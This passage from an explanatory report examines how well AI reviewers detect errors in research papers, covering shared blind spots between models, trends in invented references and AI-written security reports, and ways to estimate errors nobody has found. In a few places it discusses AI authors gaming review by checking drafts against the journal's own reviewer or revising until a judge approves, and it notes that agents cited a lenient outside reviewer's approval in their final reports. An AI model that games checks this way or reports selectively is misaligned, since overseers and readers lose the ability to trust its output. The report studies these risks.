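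Nguyen and colleagues found a similar split between human and AI reviewers on 70 machine-learning papers. In an average paper, about 7 paragraphs received comments from both human and AI reviewers, 15 from AI reviewers only and 9 from human reviewers only. Human reviewers wrote 39% of all the comments but 80% of those about the paper as a whole, such as whether the idea was new.

So AI reviewers raise points that human reviewers leave out. Neither study shows how many of these points would change a conclusion, and human reviewers may have noticed some of the flaws and decided they weren't worth mentioning.

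### When reviewers share blind spots

Suppose two reviewers each catch 70% of errors. If their misses are independent, both miss an error 0.3 × 0.3 = 9% of the time. If they are identical, the second reviewer misses exactly what the first missed, and 30% get through. For cases in between, let *r* be the correlation between their misses, which is 0 for independent reviewers and 1 for identical ones. The share that both miss is

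0.09 + 0.21*r*.

If two reviewers each catch 70% of errors and the correlation between their misses is *r* = 0.5, both miss 19.5% of errors. The second reviewer therefore catches only about a third of what the first one missed, instead of the 70% it would catch if their misses were independent.

Two copies of one model find nearly the same errors. Litvak ran models three times on the same papers, and the extra runs found no additional errors. Different systems overlap less. On the astrophysics papers, SKEPTHICAL found 70.6% of the errors and Claude Code, with detailed instructions, found 61.0%. Their detections had a correlation of 0.27, so together they would miss about 17% of the errors, compared with 11% if they were independent.

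Pooling many systems helps, but less than multiplying their miss rates would suggest. The eleven systems on Litvak's leaderboard each found between 30 and 71 of the 100 errors. If their misses were independent, together they would miss only about one error in 6,500, but everything Litvak ran still missed seven of the 100. In the test by Nguyen and colleagues, six models running inside OpenAIReview together missed 16.7% of the errors. The best two alone would have missed only 9% if their misses were independent.

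One way to express this is to ask how many independent reviewers, each as good as the best one in the pool, would miss as little as the whole pool. If the best reviewer's detection rate is *d*, the number *k* satisfies

(1 − *d*)ᵏ = share missed by the pool.

For Litvak's systems, *k* is about 2.1, and for the six models it is about 1.4. Part of the reason is that some errors are harder than others for every reviewer, which would hold even if the models had nothing in common. (The same overlap can help estimate how many errors nobody found, which a later section explains.)

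Pooling comments from several AI reviewers also adds up their false alarms. Litvak's eleven systems made 3,641 comments on ten papers, or about 364 per paper, including duplicates.

AI graders behave similarly. The nine model judges mentioned earlier, from the survey *Checking the Checkers*, were worth about two independent votes. By the usual formula, *n* judges whose votes all have the same pairwise correlation *r* are worth *n*/[1 + (*n* − 1)*r*] independent ones, which implies an *r* of about 0.44 here. At that correlation, a hundred judges would be worth only about 2.3, so adding more of the same kind would barely help.

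Human reviewers seem to differ from each other more than AI reviewers do. Kim and colleagues found that two AI reviewers overlapped on 21% of their criticisms, and two human reviewers on 3%. Replacing a panel of three people with three models would therefore narrow the range of problems raised, even if each model were as good as a person. But the low overlap between people may be partly due to each person mentioning only a few of many optional points, so it is not purely an advantage.

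### Do the shared mistakes grow as models improve?

Two 2025 studies, both summarised in *Three Ceilings* (Bauer, 2026), suggest that different language models tend to make the same errors. One, by Kim et al. (not the group behind the *Nature* study), compared more than 350 models. On one leaderboard, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. If each question had four options, two models picking wrong answers at random would agree a third of the time. Larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different developers and had different designs.

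The other study, by Goel et al., found that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable. It also found that when nine models acted as judges, they gave higher scores to models that resembled them, with an average correlation of 0.84 between similarity and score. Choosing a judge from another company does not solve this, because models from different companies can still be alike.

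Both results concern answers to test questions and the grading of answers. Two models that pick the same wrong option may not overlook the same flaw in a 30-page paper, though they would do both if they tended to find the same wrong arguments convincing. If the trend extends to reviewing, stronger AI reviewers will catch more of the old errors, but they will also overlook a growing share of the errors that remain in papers by strong AI authors.

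Bauer builds this trend into a theoretical model of liability for expert work. The model divides AI errors into random and shared parts, and assumes that the shared part makes up more of the total as AI improves. A client who checks the work with a similar AI then has more trouble proving that a failure occurred. Bauer takes the trend from the two 2025 studies, so his model is not additional evidence for it. His argument excludes work that can be checked mechanically, for example by compiling a program or verifying a formal proof.

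An AI author may run the journal's reviewer on its own drafts before submitting them. The reviewer then finds nothing at the journal, because the author has already fixed the errors it can detect. Training against a judge has a similar effect. If 20% of drafts are flawed and the reviewer catches 70% of those, 6% are still flawed after the author's corrections, and all of them get past the journal. If the journal used an independent and equally good reviewer, only 1.8% would get past.

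### Checking by computation and retrieval

One reason for optimism is that some programs test claims instead of just reading them. Recalculating a percentage shows whether it is correct, regardless of who wrote it or how convincing the text is. SKEPTHICAL has separate parts that recalculate numbers in Python, test equations and units with algebra software, and download cited papers to check whether they support the claims attributed to them. A fourth part uses models from several companies to look for general problems.

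Claude Code can also do some of this, since it can run scripts and download papers. The table shows the share of planted errors that four reviewers found in the astrophysics papers. Each reviewer had instructions listing the kinds of error to check. The last column gives the overall share for the machine-learning papers.

| Reviewer | Citations | Numbers | Mathematics | General issues | All astrophysics | All machine learning |
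|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7, reading only | 20.9% | 79.1% | 55.0% | 58.1% | 53.3% | 72.2% |
| Claude Code, same model with tools | 26.7% | 91.1% | 71.4% | 55.6% | 61.0% | 73.3% |
| GPT-5.5, reading only | 18.2% | 79.5% | 75.6% | 72.7% | 61.3% | 81.1% |
| SKEPTHICAL | 46.7% | 80.0% | 73.8% | 82.2% | 70.6% | 76.7% |

Giving Claude Opus 4.7 the tools raised its detection of wrong numbers by 12 points and of faulty mathematics by 16. This is the cleanest evidence that computation helps, because the model and instructions stayed the same. The agent wrote 21 longer scripts to check the papers' numbers. When given only a one-sentence request for a referee report, it wrote none and found fewer errors than the same model without tools (28.8% versus 36.7%).

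The difference between having a tool and using it also matters for checking citations. Claude Code could have downloaded the cited papers but never did. SKEPTHICAL is required to download them, and it caught 46.7% of the citation errors in astrophysics, while no other system caught more than 26.7%. On the machine-learning papers, SKEPTHICAL caught 53.3%, and the best model that only read the paper caught 57.8%. The models' training seems to cover that literature well enough for them to detect many misattributions without looking up the sources. Retrieval should matter most in fields where that coverage is thin, which may include the newest research in any field.

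Mechanical checks can also be independent of each other. On citations and numbers, the errors SKEPTHICAL found had almost no correlation (about 0.04) with those Claude Code found. Together, the two would miss only about 2% of the wrong numbers but about 40% of the citation errors.

SKEPTHICAL's weak point is that a model still has to choose what to check. Its numerical checks found 27 of the 36 wrong numbers that its reviews reported, and its citation checks found 11 of the 21 citation errors. These checks missed errors mainly because the program had never selected the claims for checking. The algebra software found only 7 of the 31 faulty formulas, and models reading the whole paper found most of the others. SKEPTHICAL's lead over a simpler approach also depends on which one it is compared with. GPT-5.5 with the 471-word prompt found 68.9% of the astrophysics errors, and SKEPTHICAL's 70.6%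 was not significantly better, though SKEPTHICAL's flags were far more reliable. SKEPTHICAL cost about $2.41 and took 24 minutes per paper, compared with about 55 cents and two minutes for a single model with detailed instructions.

A script that checks whether a paper's numbers agree with one another can't catch a leaked test set. None of the six benchmarks planted errors in code or data, so their scores don't measure how well AI reviewers catch such errors. The chemistry example suggests that AI reviewers might catch some of them if they are given the code and open it.

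### What planted errors leave out

An error planted in a finished paper can leave a contradiction that an author's own error may not. In one case, the abstract of an astrophysics paper was changed to give 140 galaxies, while the text and a table still gave 14. A reviewer can find this by comparing the numbers. An AI author who miscounted the galaxies at the start would probably write the same wrong number everywhere, leaving no contradiction. Many planted errors leave such traces, so scores on them probably overstate how well the same reviewer would catch an author's own mistakes.

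An AI reviewer may also recognise patterns in the errors that a model plants. Tu and colleagues found that models often had higher precision on errors they had planted themselves. Nguyen and colleagues used models to plant and check the errors in their study, and warn that these models may treat the same things as noticeable as the models being tested. They examined 40 of the planted errors by hand and found that 33 were genuine, 2 were not errors and 5 were unclear.

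Benchmarks give conflicting results on whether stronger models plant subtler errors. Xi and colleagues found that reviewers caught fewer of GPT-5's errors than of Gemini 2.5 Pro's. DeepSeek's reasoning model, for example, caught 28% of GPT-5's and 39% of Gemini's. But GPT-5 had removed many more of its own easy errors beforehand, which could explain the whole difference. In the benchmark by Tu and colleagues, GPT-5's errors were the easiest to find on average and Grok 4's the hardest. Planting a subtle error is a different skill from avoiding obvious ones, so neither result is much evidence about the mistakes a model makes by accident.

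There is a little evidence on AI-written papers. *Evaluating Sakana's AI Scientist* (2025) examined a system that carries out research and reviews it. Its reviewer recommended rejecting all seven papers the system produced but overlooked serious flaws, including faulty experimental results. Since it rejected all seven, these verdicts don't show whether it can tell good work from bad. The models of early 2025 were also much weaker than today's.

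A reviewer's detection rate depends on the mix of errors as much as on their origin. OpenAIReview with GPT-5.5 found 85% of experimental flaws and 47% of small changes to formulas. At those rates, it would catch 81% of errors in a field where nine in ten are experimental flaws and the rest are slips in formulas, but 51% if the proportions were reversed. Litvak spread his errors evenly over the categories in his list, and says that nobody knows how common each kind is in real papers.

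An AI reviewer can also learn patterns specific to the benchmark it was trained on. Tu and colleagues trained a small model on their dataset of planted errors, and it found 57% of the errors in new sections from the same dataset. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* tested this model on whole papers with a different set of planted errors, and the model found 2.3% of them in astrophysics and 2.8% in machine learning. Errors are harder to find in whole papers than in single sections, but the gap is large enough to suggest that much of what the model had learned did not carry over to the second test.

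### Reviewers against subtler errors

Better models also make better reviewers, which can offset the fact that their remaining mistakes are harder to catch. Suppose 20% of an old model's papers are flawed and reviewers miss 30% of the flawed ones, so *U*, the share of all papers with undetected flaws, is 6%. Only 10% of a new model's papers are flawed, but the mistakes are so subtle that the same reviewers miss 75% of the flawed papers, and *U* rises to 7.5%. If the reviewers also improve and miss less than 60% of the new model's flawed papers, *U* falls below 6%.

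There is some evidence on how fast AI reviewers improve. In March 2026, the best model found 60 of Litvak's 100 errors. In June, GPT-5.5 found 71, so the best model's miss rate fell from 40% to 29%. In the example, the same proportional cut would lower the miss rate on subtle mistakes from 75% to about 54%. *U* would then be 5.4%, slightly lower than at the start, so three months of progress would be just enough to keep it from rising.

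This calculation assumes that better reviewers gain as much on subtle mistakes as on planted ones, which nobody has shown. Progress was also uneven, since Claude Opus 4.8 found 52 errors in June and the older Opus 4.6 had found 59 in March, though gaps of a few errors on a set of 100 may be chance. *Variation in Verification* measured how much harder a strong author's mistakes are to find, but on short problems with the reviewer held fixed.

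The result may also differ by kind of mistake. An AI reviewer that runs code already misses fewer than one in ten planted wrong numbers, and better authors are unlikely to make arithmetic errors that a script can't find. But pooling every system that Litvak ran did not help with the seven hardest cases of omitted information, and a better author has no particular reason to make omissions easier to notice.

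## Is low-quality AI research disappearing, or only becoming harder to see?

No published measurement shows that low-quality AI research is disappearing. The few counts that cover several years track invented references and mistakes that a language model can spot in a paper, and these rose until 2025. Editors' impressions since then don't show whether the work has improved or only looks better. The strongest evidence that low-quality AI output can actually decline comes from a software project, rather than from research, where maintainers check each AI-written report they receive.

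### The claims on each side

Daniel Stenberg has made the most confident statements that slop is gone. He leads curl, a free program for transferring data that has billions of installations. During 2025, people sent the project many reports of security flaws that a language model had made up. On 22 April 2026, Stenberg wrote in *High-Quality Chaos* (2026) that "the slop situation is not a problem anymore". He said of the slop reports, "They're gone", in a LinkedIn post quoted in Elektroniktidningen's *New problem*. His blog post of 22 October, *ignore the slop* (2026), has the heading "The slop is gone".

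For research papers, the claim is more often a forecast. On 16 July 2026, H. Holden Thorp, the editor-in-chief of *Science*, published the editorial "AI in scientific publishing: Slower, worse, and more expensive". Eight days later, the Chinese site Huxiu carried a ten-point reply by Zhao Bin of Fudan University, *AI在科学出版中并非更慢更差更贵* ("AI in scientific publishing is not slower, worse or more expensive"). Zhao argues that Thorp mistakes temporary problems for permanent ones, and notes that people once distrusted Wikipedia and preprint servers too. He blames bad papers on the pressure to publish. He cites models' ability to reason in steps and look up sources as evidence of improvement, and also counts it as progress that AI output is becoming harder to identify.

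In September 2026, Gusev and Bernal Neira, who ran the swarms of agents at Purdue University, wrote that their agents' output "is not noise". They based this on reading part of the output themselves.

By contrast, *AI research papers are getting better* (Dzieza, 2026), a feature in The Verge, treats the improvement itself as the problem. Its subtitle says that journal editors and reviewers are facing a flood of AI-generated papers that are "almost impossible to detect". The physicist Jonathan Oppenheim, quoted in *Theoretical Physics Slop*, expects "papers that pass peer review because they look technically correct". He had read a published physics paper with an AI-contributed idea and needed a while to see that it was nonsense. Daniel Lemire, a computer scientist who edits a journal, gives a reason why such papers reach reviewers. In *Writing a paper is no longer a signal* (2026), he explains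 that a finished paper no longer shows that somebody put in a great deal of work.

The two sides agree that AI-written papers look better than they did, but disagree about whether a paper's appearance is a guide to its content. The word "detect" obscures part of this disagreement because it can mean recognising that a machine wrote a paper, as in Dzieza's subtitle, or finding the paper's mistakes, as in the detection rate *d*. *Analyses find thousands of scientific papers with AI-generated errors* (Rock-Torcivia, 2026) mentions a 2023 study in which researchers failed to recognise a third of the medical abstracts that ChatGPT had written and mistook 14% of the human-written ones for AI. Neither figure measures whether the abstracts were correct. A paper that nobody can identify as AI-written may be sound, as Zhao hopes, or it may contain errors that readers can no longer suspect from its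 prose.

### What a fall in caught errors can mean

The rate of caught errors, *C*, is the error rate, *p*, times the probability of detecting an error, *d*. A fall in *C* therefore means little without a separate estimate of *d*, which most commonly cited measures of research quality lack.

A drop in complaints about poor AI-written papers could mean that there are fewer of them or that they are harder to notice. Mohammad Hosseini, an AI ethics researcher at Northwestern University, helped to evaluate about 500 submissions to the journal *Accountability in Research* in 2025. He said in Undark's *Will AI Help or Hinder Scientific Publishing?* (2026) that editors have "a good nose" for AI-generated papers because these can be very incoherent, with abrupt jumps in logic. Suppose, using made-up figures, that a journal receives 60 poor AI-written papers in one year, 40 of them incoherent, and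 that its editor notices only five incoherent ones the next year. There would be 25 poor papers left if the other 35 authors had stopped submitting, but still 60 if they had switched to a model that writes smoother prose. The editor would report the same improvement in either case.

Good writing used to be a reasonable clue to good research. AIChE's *LLMs Enable Scientists to Publish Faster, but Quality Is a Question* (2026) describes a study, led by Mathijs De Vaan of the University of California, Berkeley, of scientists who adopted language models. Poor writing went with poorer research in papers that people wrote themselves, but the relationship reversed in papers written with a language model, where polished, complex writing often accompanied work that journals did not accept. An editor who judges papers by their prose is therefore more likely to be misled than before. The study measured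 quality by journal acceptance, though, which is itself prone to error.

Other clues are accidents that an author can easily remove. Some papers still contain phrases such as "regenerate response", copied from a chatbot's interface. James Heathers, who investigates suspicious research, found the same few errors in about 200 papers, including "Kolmogorovor" for the mathematician Kolmogorov. He suspects that a paper mill, a business that sells ready-made papers, sold variants of a single paper. A spell-checker would have hidden the connection without improving the results.

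Complaints also depend on the number of papers. An editor who receives many more manuscripts may see more bad ones and say that things are getting worse, even if the share of bad manuscripts has fallen.

Rejection rates mix the rejection of flawed papers with the rejection of sound ones. The share of submissions that reviewers reject is

*pd* + (1 − *p*)*f*,

where *f* is the false-alarm rate. At an error rate of 10%, with *d* at 30% and *f* at 5%, the rejection rate is 7.5%. If the error rate halves but reviewers become warier and reject 6.3% of the sound papers, the rejection rate is still 7.5%. And a conference with room for a quarter of its submissions will reject three quarters of them however good they are.

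Acceptance is also weak evidence of an AI paper's quality. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* notes that in 2014 and 2021, NeurIPS sent some submissions to two separate committees. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if reviewed again. A developer can also submit many papers and report only the ones that were accepted. If each paper has a 10% chance of acceptance regardless of quality, 20 submissions have an 88% chance of producing at least one acceptance.

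Scores from AI judges can rise because the author revised the paper until the judge approved, and people seldom check the judges' work. Gusev and Bernal Neira mention ScientistTwo, a system whose builders generated 86 papers from 107 problems and assessed them mainly with AI reviewers, while human reviewers read 33 of the papers.

### Invented references up to 2025

Invented references are the only kind of mistake for which *d* is high and depends little on the reviewer, because a program can search for each entry. Changes in the number found should therefore follow changes in *p*.

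The largest count of papers with fabricated references covers 2.5 million papers. According to Rock-Torcivia, 2,564 biomedical papers contained one or two fabricated references and 246 contained three or more, together about one paper in 890. The rate in 2025 was more than 12 times the rate in 2023. Maxim Topaz, a co-author of the study, told *Nature* that the figures are underestimates. *HalluCitation Matters* found a similar jump in computational linguistics between 2024 and 2025.

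A lookup could exaggerate such a rise, because databases may not yet list the newest genuine papers. That could hardly produce a twelvefold increase.

The direction of the trend is more certain than the share of papers affected. The share Ansari found among NeurIPS papers from 2025 differs by a factor of about five from the share Russinovich and colleagues found at NeurIPS and USENIX Security, even though both counted the kind of error that is easiest to check.

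These counts also end in 2025, so they don't rule out an improvement in 2026. A fall would not be surprising, because a reference check costs a few cents and agents can run one before they submit. If they do, invented references could nearly vanish within a year or two, even if authors redo none of their analyses.

The trend in invented references is weak evidence about errors that only reanalysis can detect. Access to a bibliographic database removes invented references but not faulty analyses, which people can find only by rerunning the code on the data. The four civil-war papers with data leakage would have passed any reference checker if their bibliographies were genuine.

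A reference can also be real but not support the sentence that cites it. This error is harder to find, as the planted citation errors in the last section showed, and an author who looks up every title may well keep making it.

Even errors that a program can find stay in the literature if nobody acts on the result. Of the biomedical papers with fabricated references, 1.6% (about 45) have since been retracted or corrected. None of the retractions was for the fake references and none of the corrections dealt with them, so a count of retractions for fake references would miss the problem entirely. The affected papers include 28 clinical trial reports and 79 systematic reviews, which doctors use when they write treatment guidelines.

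### One checker for eight years of papers

Using the same checker on old and new papers avoids confusion from reviewers changing from year to year. In *To Err Is Human*, Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025) built such a checker from GPT-5. One copy of the model searched each paper for objective mistakes, such as wrong formulas, miscalculations and contradictions between the text and a table. A second copy removed false alarms from the list. They ran the checker on 2,500 published papers from ICLR, NeurIPS and the journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* (TMLR).

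The checker found an average of 4.66 mistakes per paper, and at least one mistake in 99.2% of papers. Just over half of the mistakes concerned mathematics. The share of papers with at least one potentially substantive mistake was 23.8% for ICLR, 30.8% for NeurIPS and 36.0% for TMLR.

Most of the mistakes were minor. One exception was in a paper on optimal control that ICLR accepted in 2020, where three of the four main theoretical results depended on an invalid comparison of two probability distributions. "Substantive" still covers more than the errors that count toward *p*, because it includes anything that could confuse a typical reader in a way that isn't obvious.

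To measure the checker's precision, the share of its flags that were right, Bianchi and colleagues reviewed all 316 flags it raised in 60 papers and confirmed 263, or 83.2%. Many of the false alarms came from misread files. In one, the software that converted the paper to text had dropped a square root, and the checker flagged the resulting formula. To measure recall, the share of real mistakes that it finds, they planted 90 errors in copies of five of their own papers. The checker found 60.0% of them, ranging from 66.7% of the mathematical errors to 53.8% of the wrong cross-references.

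About one flag in six is false and about four mistakes in ten go unflagged, so 4.66 is not an estimate of the true number. The next section shows how to correct for both kinds of error. The tests are also limited because Bianchi and colleagues judged the flags themselves, in papers they had picked because the checker had flagged something substantive. They and the checker only partly agreed on which mistakes were substantive. Of the confirmed mistakes, the checker marked 76 as substantive and people marked 86, with 62 in common.

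The average rose over time at all three venues.

| Venue | First period | 2025 | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS (from 2021) | 3.8 | 5.9 | 55% |
| ICLR (from 2018) | 4.1 | 5.2 | 27% |
| TMLR (from 2022–23) | 5.0 | 5.5 | 10% |

Longer appendices don't explain all of the increase, since the NeurIPS average also rose when the checker read only the first ten pages. The trend is some evidence that published AI research isn't getting cleaner, at least for mistakes that show in the text.

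The increase in published mistakes is not evidence about AI-written research. Bianchi and colleagues did not record which authors had used a language model, and the ICLR series starts in 2018, years before most researchers had access to one. All the papers had also passed review, so more mistakes in print can mean that authors made more or that overloaded reviewers caught fewer. ICLR submissions rose from 1,013 in 2018 to 19,619 for 2026.

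Reading the rise as an increase in mistakes also assumes that the checker works equally well on every year's papers. The number of flags per paper is the true number of mistakes times recall, divided by precision. Suppose that between 2021 and 2025 recall rose from 55% to 70%, and precision fell from 90% to 75% because newer papers use unfamiliar notation. Flags would then increase by 53% even if the number of mistakes stayed the same, which is nearly the whole rise at NeurIPS. Nothing suggests that the checker drifted this much, but Bianchi and colleagues give one precision and one recall for all the years together.

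A future fall in detected errors would be harder to interpret than this rise. The checker costs less than 50 cents a paper, and Bianchi and colleagues recommend that authors run it before they submit. If many do, the mistakes GPT-5 can detect will become rare in published papers, but the four in ten it misses may not.

### Graders who had worked on the question for months

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* used graders who were meant to notice more than a conference reviewer does. The study took the central research question from each of two papers submitted to NeurIPS 2026 but not yet public. It gave each question to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8, with six days, $3,000 of model usage and computing time for experiments. The original authors, who had spent months on the same question, then graded the agent's paper as they would a conference submission.

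The graders rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had done all the engineering without help, including hundreds of experiments, and had started with ideas much like the authors' own, but they made mistakes of judgement. In the first paper, on controlling the characters that a language model takes on, the agent tested traits that it seemed to have picked by hand and used a measure that may have been circular. In the second, the agent had to detect when a model for tables of data meets data unlike its training data. It tried a few signals from inside the model on small, artificial examples. When all the signals failed, it concluded that no such signal could help. Viet Nguyen, who graded the paper, called this a "proof by example".

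Under the definition of *p*, that paper is flawed, because its main claim goes far beyond its evidence. But the flaw was visible to AI reviewers, who had raised the same objection. One noted that failure with six hand-designed statistics does not show that nothing works. In about fifteen rounds of revision, the agents' own reviewing program never recommended acceptance. Both papers also exceeded the page limit, which is enough for rejection without review, and the first versions were so hard to read that the researchers asked for a rewrite.

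The agents failed to act on their reviewers' feedback. Serious objections appeared in long lists of minor ones, and the agents gave them all similar weight. The reviewing program was also too lenient, usually giving a "weak reject" to work that the experts rejected outright. One outside AI reviewing tool recommended accepting the early drafts, and both agents cited this in their final reports.

These two papers do not support the theory that AI agents are disguising low-quality research. The researchers read the agents' logs and code and found no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented results to make the papers look stronger. Seven of the eleven colleagues who answered a survey beforehand had expected the agents to cherry-pick.

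The way the agents answered criticism does affect how people count slop, though. When a reviewer attacked a claim, the agent usually narrowed it or added a caveat. David Africa, who graded the first paper, noticed that its hypotheses became narrower and less interesting as the agent discarded one after another. Narrow claims are less likely to be false, so this habit reduces errors but makes the paper emptier. Slop includes empty work as well as wrong work, but a checker like that of Bianchi and colleagues, which by design does not assess novelty or importance, would score such a paper as improved.

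Two papers are a small sample. The graders knew that an AI had written the papers, and may have preferred their own way of answering the question. A rerun of the second task with GPT-5.6 Sol, a model from OpenAI, failed in much the same ways. Because every paper in the study was bad, the AI reviewers' consistent rejections don't show that they would have recognised a good one.

### An unfinished check of 45 potential papers

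Gusev and Bernal Neira reached a more favourable conclusion a few weeks later. They used newer models, mostly GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, and worked in theoretical fields, where an agent can often verify its result with a proof or a calculation. They also graded the work differently. They read part of it themselves and found no major scientific error, but no human has checked most of the corpus, and they call themselves "not the best researchers" in these fields.

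Someone who reads only some of the drafts can easily find no serious errors. Suppose a fifth of the drafts contain one, and a careful reader catches it 30% of the time, the rate at which human reviewers catch planted errors. Someone who read five drafts would then find nothing 73% of the time. Gusev and Bernal Neira expect the drafts to do about as well as a batch of human submissions, with some failing review, but they call this an expectation, not a finding.

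Work can look verified when it isn't, as happened with the agents' first claim of 269 verified benchmark results, which they withdrew after an audit. Each result was a lower bound for an optimisation problem, with a certificate that another program could check. Only 188 of the original certificates passed the audit. The 203 in the final draft come from a fresh run. None of the 81 rejected bounds has turned out to be false, but they were unsupported, and without the audit a reader of the paper would have seen 269 results with machine-checked certificates.

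Agents found this and every other error that Gusev and Bernal Neira know of, before either of them had looked at the work. That is a good record for agents reviewing agents. But Gusev and Bernal Neira did not have people review the same material independently, so the known errors are only those the agents could find, and there is no human list to compare them with.

Some of the mathematical claims have proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer checks each step. These claims are the strongest part of the corpus because no reviewer has to judge the argument. Someone still has to confirm that the Lean statement matches the one in the paper, and Gusev and Bernal Neira had not yet done so.

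### Security reports that somebody checks one by one

curl offers a contrast, because its security team investigates every report. Under curl's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, the team accepts or rejects each one and explains its reasons for a rejection. Stenberg writes in *a CVE dispute* (2026) that the team first decides whether an issue is a security problem at all and only then grades its severity. Many reports come with a small program that triggers the flaw, so the team can run it and see. Few false reports should get through such a check. With *d* close to 1, *C* is close to *p*, and if the team sees fewer bad reports, people are sending fewer.

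The 2026 posts confirm the fall. curl stopped paying rewards for security reports on 1 February 2026 because of junk reports, and the reports changed from March. By April they were arriving about twice as fast as in 2025, when the rate was already more than double that of earlier years. The team confirmed 15% to 16% of them as vulnerabilities, which matched or slightly exceeded the level of 2024, before the flood of AI reports. Maintainers of more than two dozen other projects, including Firefox, Python and the Linux kernel, told Stenberg in an informal poll that they saw the same trend.

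The team's checks show that the reports improved, but not why. People who sent junk for the money may have left when the rewards stopped. Stenberg attributes the change mainly to better tools. He notes that HackerOne, the platform that handles the reports, had changed almost nothing, and that projects that don't use it saw the same improvement.

"Slop is gone" also doesn't mean that the reports are right. Between 15% and 16% were confirmed, so about five in six did not describe a vulnerability. In *High volume AI vulnerability reports*, slides for a talk on 6 October, Stenberg (2026) described AI-written reports as "polished, professional, often wrong about security". Most of them describe a real bug but are wrong about whether an attacker could use it.

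Two batches of vulnerability reports from Anthropic's tools show the difference. In May, a scan of curl by Anthropic's Claude Mythos model listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities (ITmedia, *curl作者がクローズドの「Mythos」による17万8000行のコード分析結果を公開*, 2026, a Japanese news report). In November, Anthropic's scanning service for open-source software sent 45 in a single email (Stenberg, *curl on OSS-Scanner*, 2026). The table gives the curl team's verdicts.

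| Scan | Claimed vulnerabilities | Confirmed | Ordinary bug | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos, May 2026 | 5 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Anthropic's scanning service, November 2026 | 45 | 5 | 36 | 4 |

Of the 45 reports in November, 40 were flawed if that means the main claim was wrong, and four were if it means the report pointed to no real problem. The claim that "the slop is gone" is based on the second figure. One of those four reports got the problem backwards, and its suggested fix would have created the vulnerability it warned about.

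According to Stenberg's slides, checking a report to this standard takes hours to days, and better reports take longer because a real bug with a doubtful security claim is harder to dismiss quickly than a made-up function. curl stopped accepting reports for a month in the summer of 2026. In effect, the team could limit the number of reports to what it could investigate, whereas a journal that keeps accepting submissions has to spend less time on each.

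Research papers are also harder to check than bug reports. If a program crashes curl, a maintainer can confirm it by running the program. There is seldom an equally quick way to test whether a data analysis supports its conclusion, so a journal that investigated every submission would still have a lower *d* than curl.

Even at curl, the checks cover only the flaws that somebody reports. After Mythos found its single vulnerability, outside researchers examined the same program, and a later release of curl fixed 18 publicly listed vulnerabilities, the most ever for one release. AISLE (2026), a company that sells a competing scanner, found six of them, including the oldest flaw ever reported in curl. Many of the 18 were probably already in the code that Mythos had scanned, and checking its five claims more carefully would not have revealed them.

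## How can mistakes that nobody has found be counted?

Researchers can't count unfound mistakes directly, but they can estimate how many there are. They can test reviewers on known mistakes, compare what two reviewers found, or check a sample of papers much more thoroughly than usual. Each method assumes that unfound mistakes resemble found ones in some way, and the estimate is wrong when that assumption is false.

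### Planted errors and the Rogan–Gladen correction

Suppose an AI checker flags 20% of a journal's papers. Some of the flagged papers are sound, and some flawed papers have no flag. To work back to the error rate *p*, the journal needs the checker's detection rate *d* and false-alarm rate *f*. It can measure both by planting errors in some papers, leaving others alone and recording the share of each group that the checker flags. The overall flagged share, *F*, is made up of the flawed papers that the checker catches and the sound ones that it wrongly flags:

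*F* = *pd* + (1 − *p*)*f*.

Solving for *p* gives

*p* = (*F* − *f*)/(*d* − *f*).

Suppose a checker flags 20% of all papers (*F*), including 70% of the flawed ones (*d*) and 10% of the sound ones (*f*). The share of papers that are flawed, *p*, is then (*F* − *f*)/(*d* − *f*) = 10/60, or 16.7%. Of 1,000 papers, 167 are flawed and 833 are sound. The checker flags 117 of the flawed papers and 83 of the sound ones, 200 in all. It misses the other 50 flawed papers, so the share of all papers that have undetected flaws, *U*, is 5%.

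Epidemiologists use this formula to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect test. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) applies it to AI judges and credits it to Rogan and Gladen (1978).

The estimate can be very imprecise. *Estimating SARS-CoV-2 Seroprevalence* (2021), a paper on antibody surveys, traces the uncertainty to three sources, which are the measurement of *d*, the measurement of *f* and the survey itself. If the journal measured *d* on 100 flawed papers and *f* on 100 sound ones, the 95% interval for *p* would run from about 7% to 26%. Most of that width comes from uncertainty in *f*, because most papers are sound and a small error in *f* affects all of them. Surveying 10,000 papers instead of 1,000 would barely narrow the interval, but measuring *f* on 1,000 sound papers would narrow it to about 11% to 22%.

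*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction becomes unstable when *d* is close to *f*. In the example, one extra percentage point of flagged papers adds 1.7 points to *p*. With *d* at 25% and *f* at 15%, it would add 10 points. If the flagged share is lower than *f*, the estimate is negative, as *A Priori Determination of the Pretest Probability* (2024) points out. A negative estimate means either that the flagged share was low by chance or that the measured *f* is too high for the papers in the survey.

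Undetected mistakes are hardest to count when a checker flags nothing. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes an AI judge that caught about a fifth of the defects in the work of AI agents handling transactions. On one data set the judge flagged nothing. The data set may have had no defects, or the judge may have been unable to detect them. The paper concludes that a reader who sees only this 0% can't put any upper limit on the true defect rate without independent human checks.

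The correction also works for mistakes per paper. Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues' checker, described in the last section, raised 4.66 flags per paper, with a precision of 0.832 and a recall of 0.600. Multiplying the flags by the precision and dividing by the recall gives an estimated 6.5 mistakes per paper, of which about 2.6 went unflagged. Because Bianchi and colleagues planted only 90 errors, the recall could plausibly be anywhere from 50% to 70%, which would put the total between 5.5 and 7.8.

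Litvak suggests making this correction separately for each kind of error. If reviewers catch 10% of one kind, its count is multiplied by ten. For the four kinds that Bianchi and colleagues distinguished, this gives about 6.3 mistakes per paper, nearly the same as before. Litvak notes that the method fails for a kind of error that no system catches, because a count of zero stays zero when multiplied.

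### Planted errors and natural ones

The correction assumes that reviewers find natural errors as often as planted ones. *RTLReviewBench* (Mahmud, 2026) tested this assumption on code that describes computer circuits. Each of 42 designs had a correct version, a version with a bug that a language model had made by accident, and a version with a single planted change. Twelve models judged the versions one at a time. They missed 28 of 504 natural bugs (5.6%) and 9 of 504 planted ones (1.8%). They wrongly rejected the correct versions at about the same rate in both comparisons (22% and 21%).

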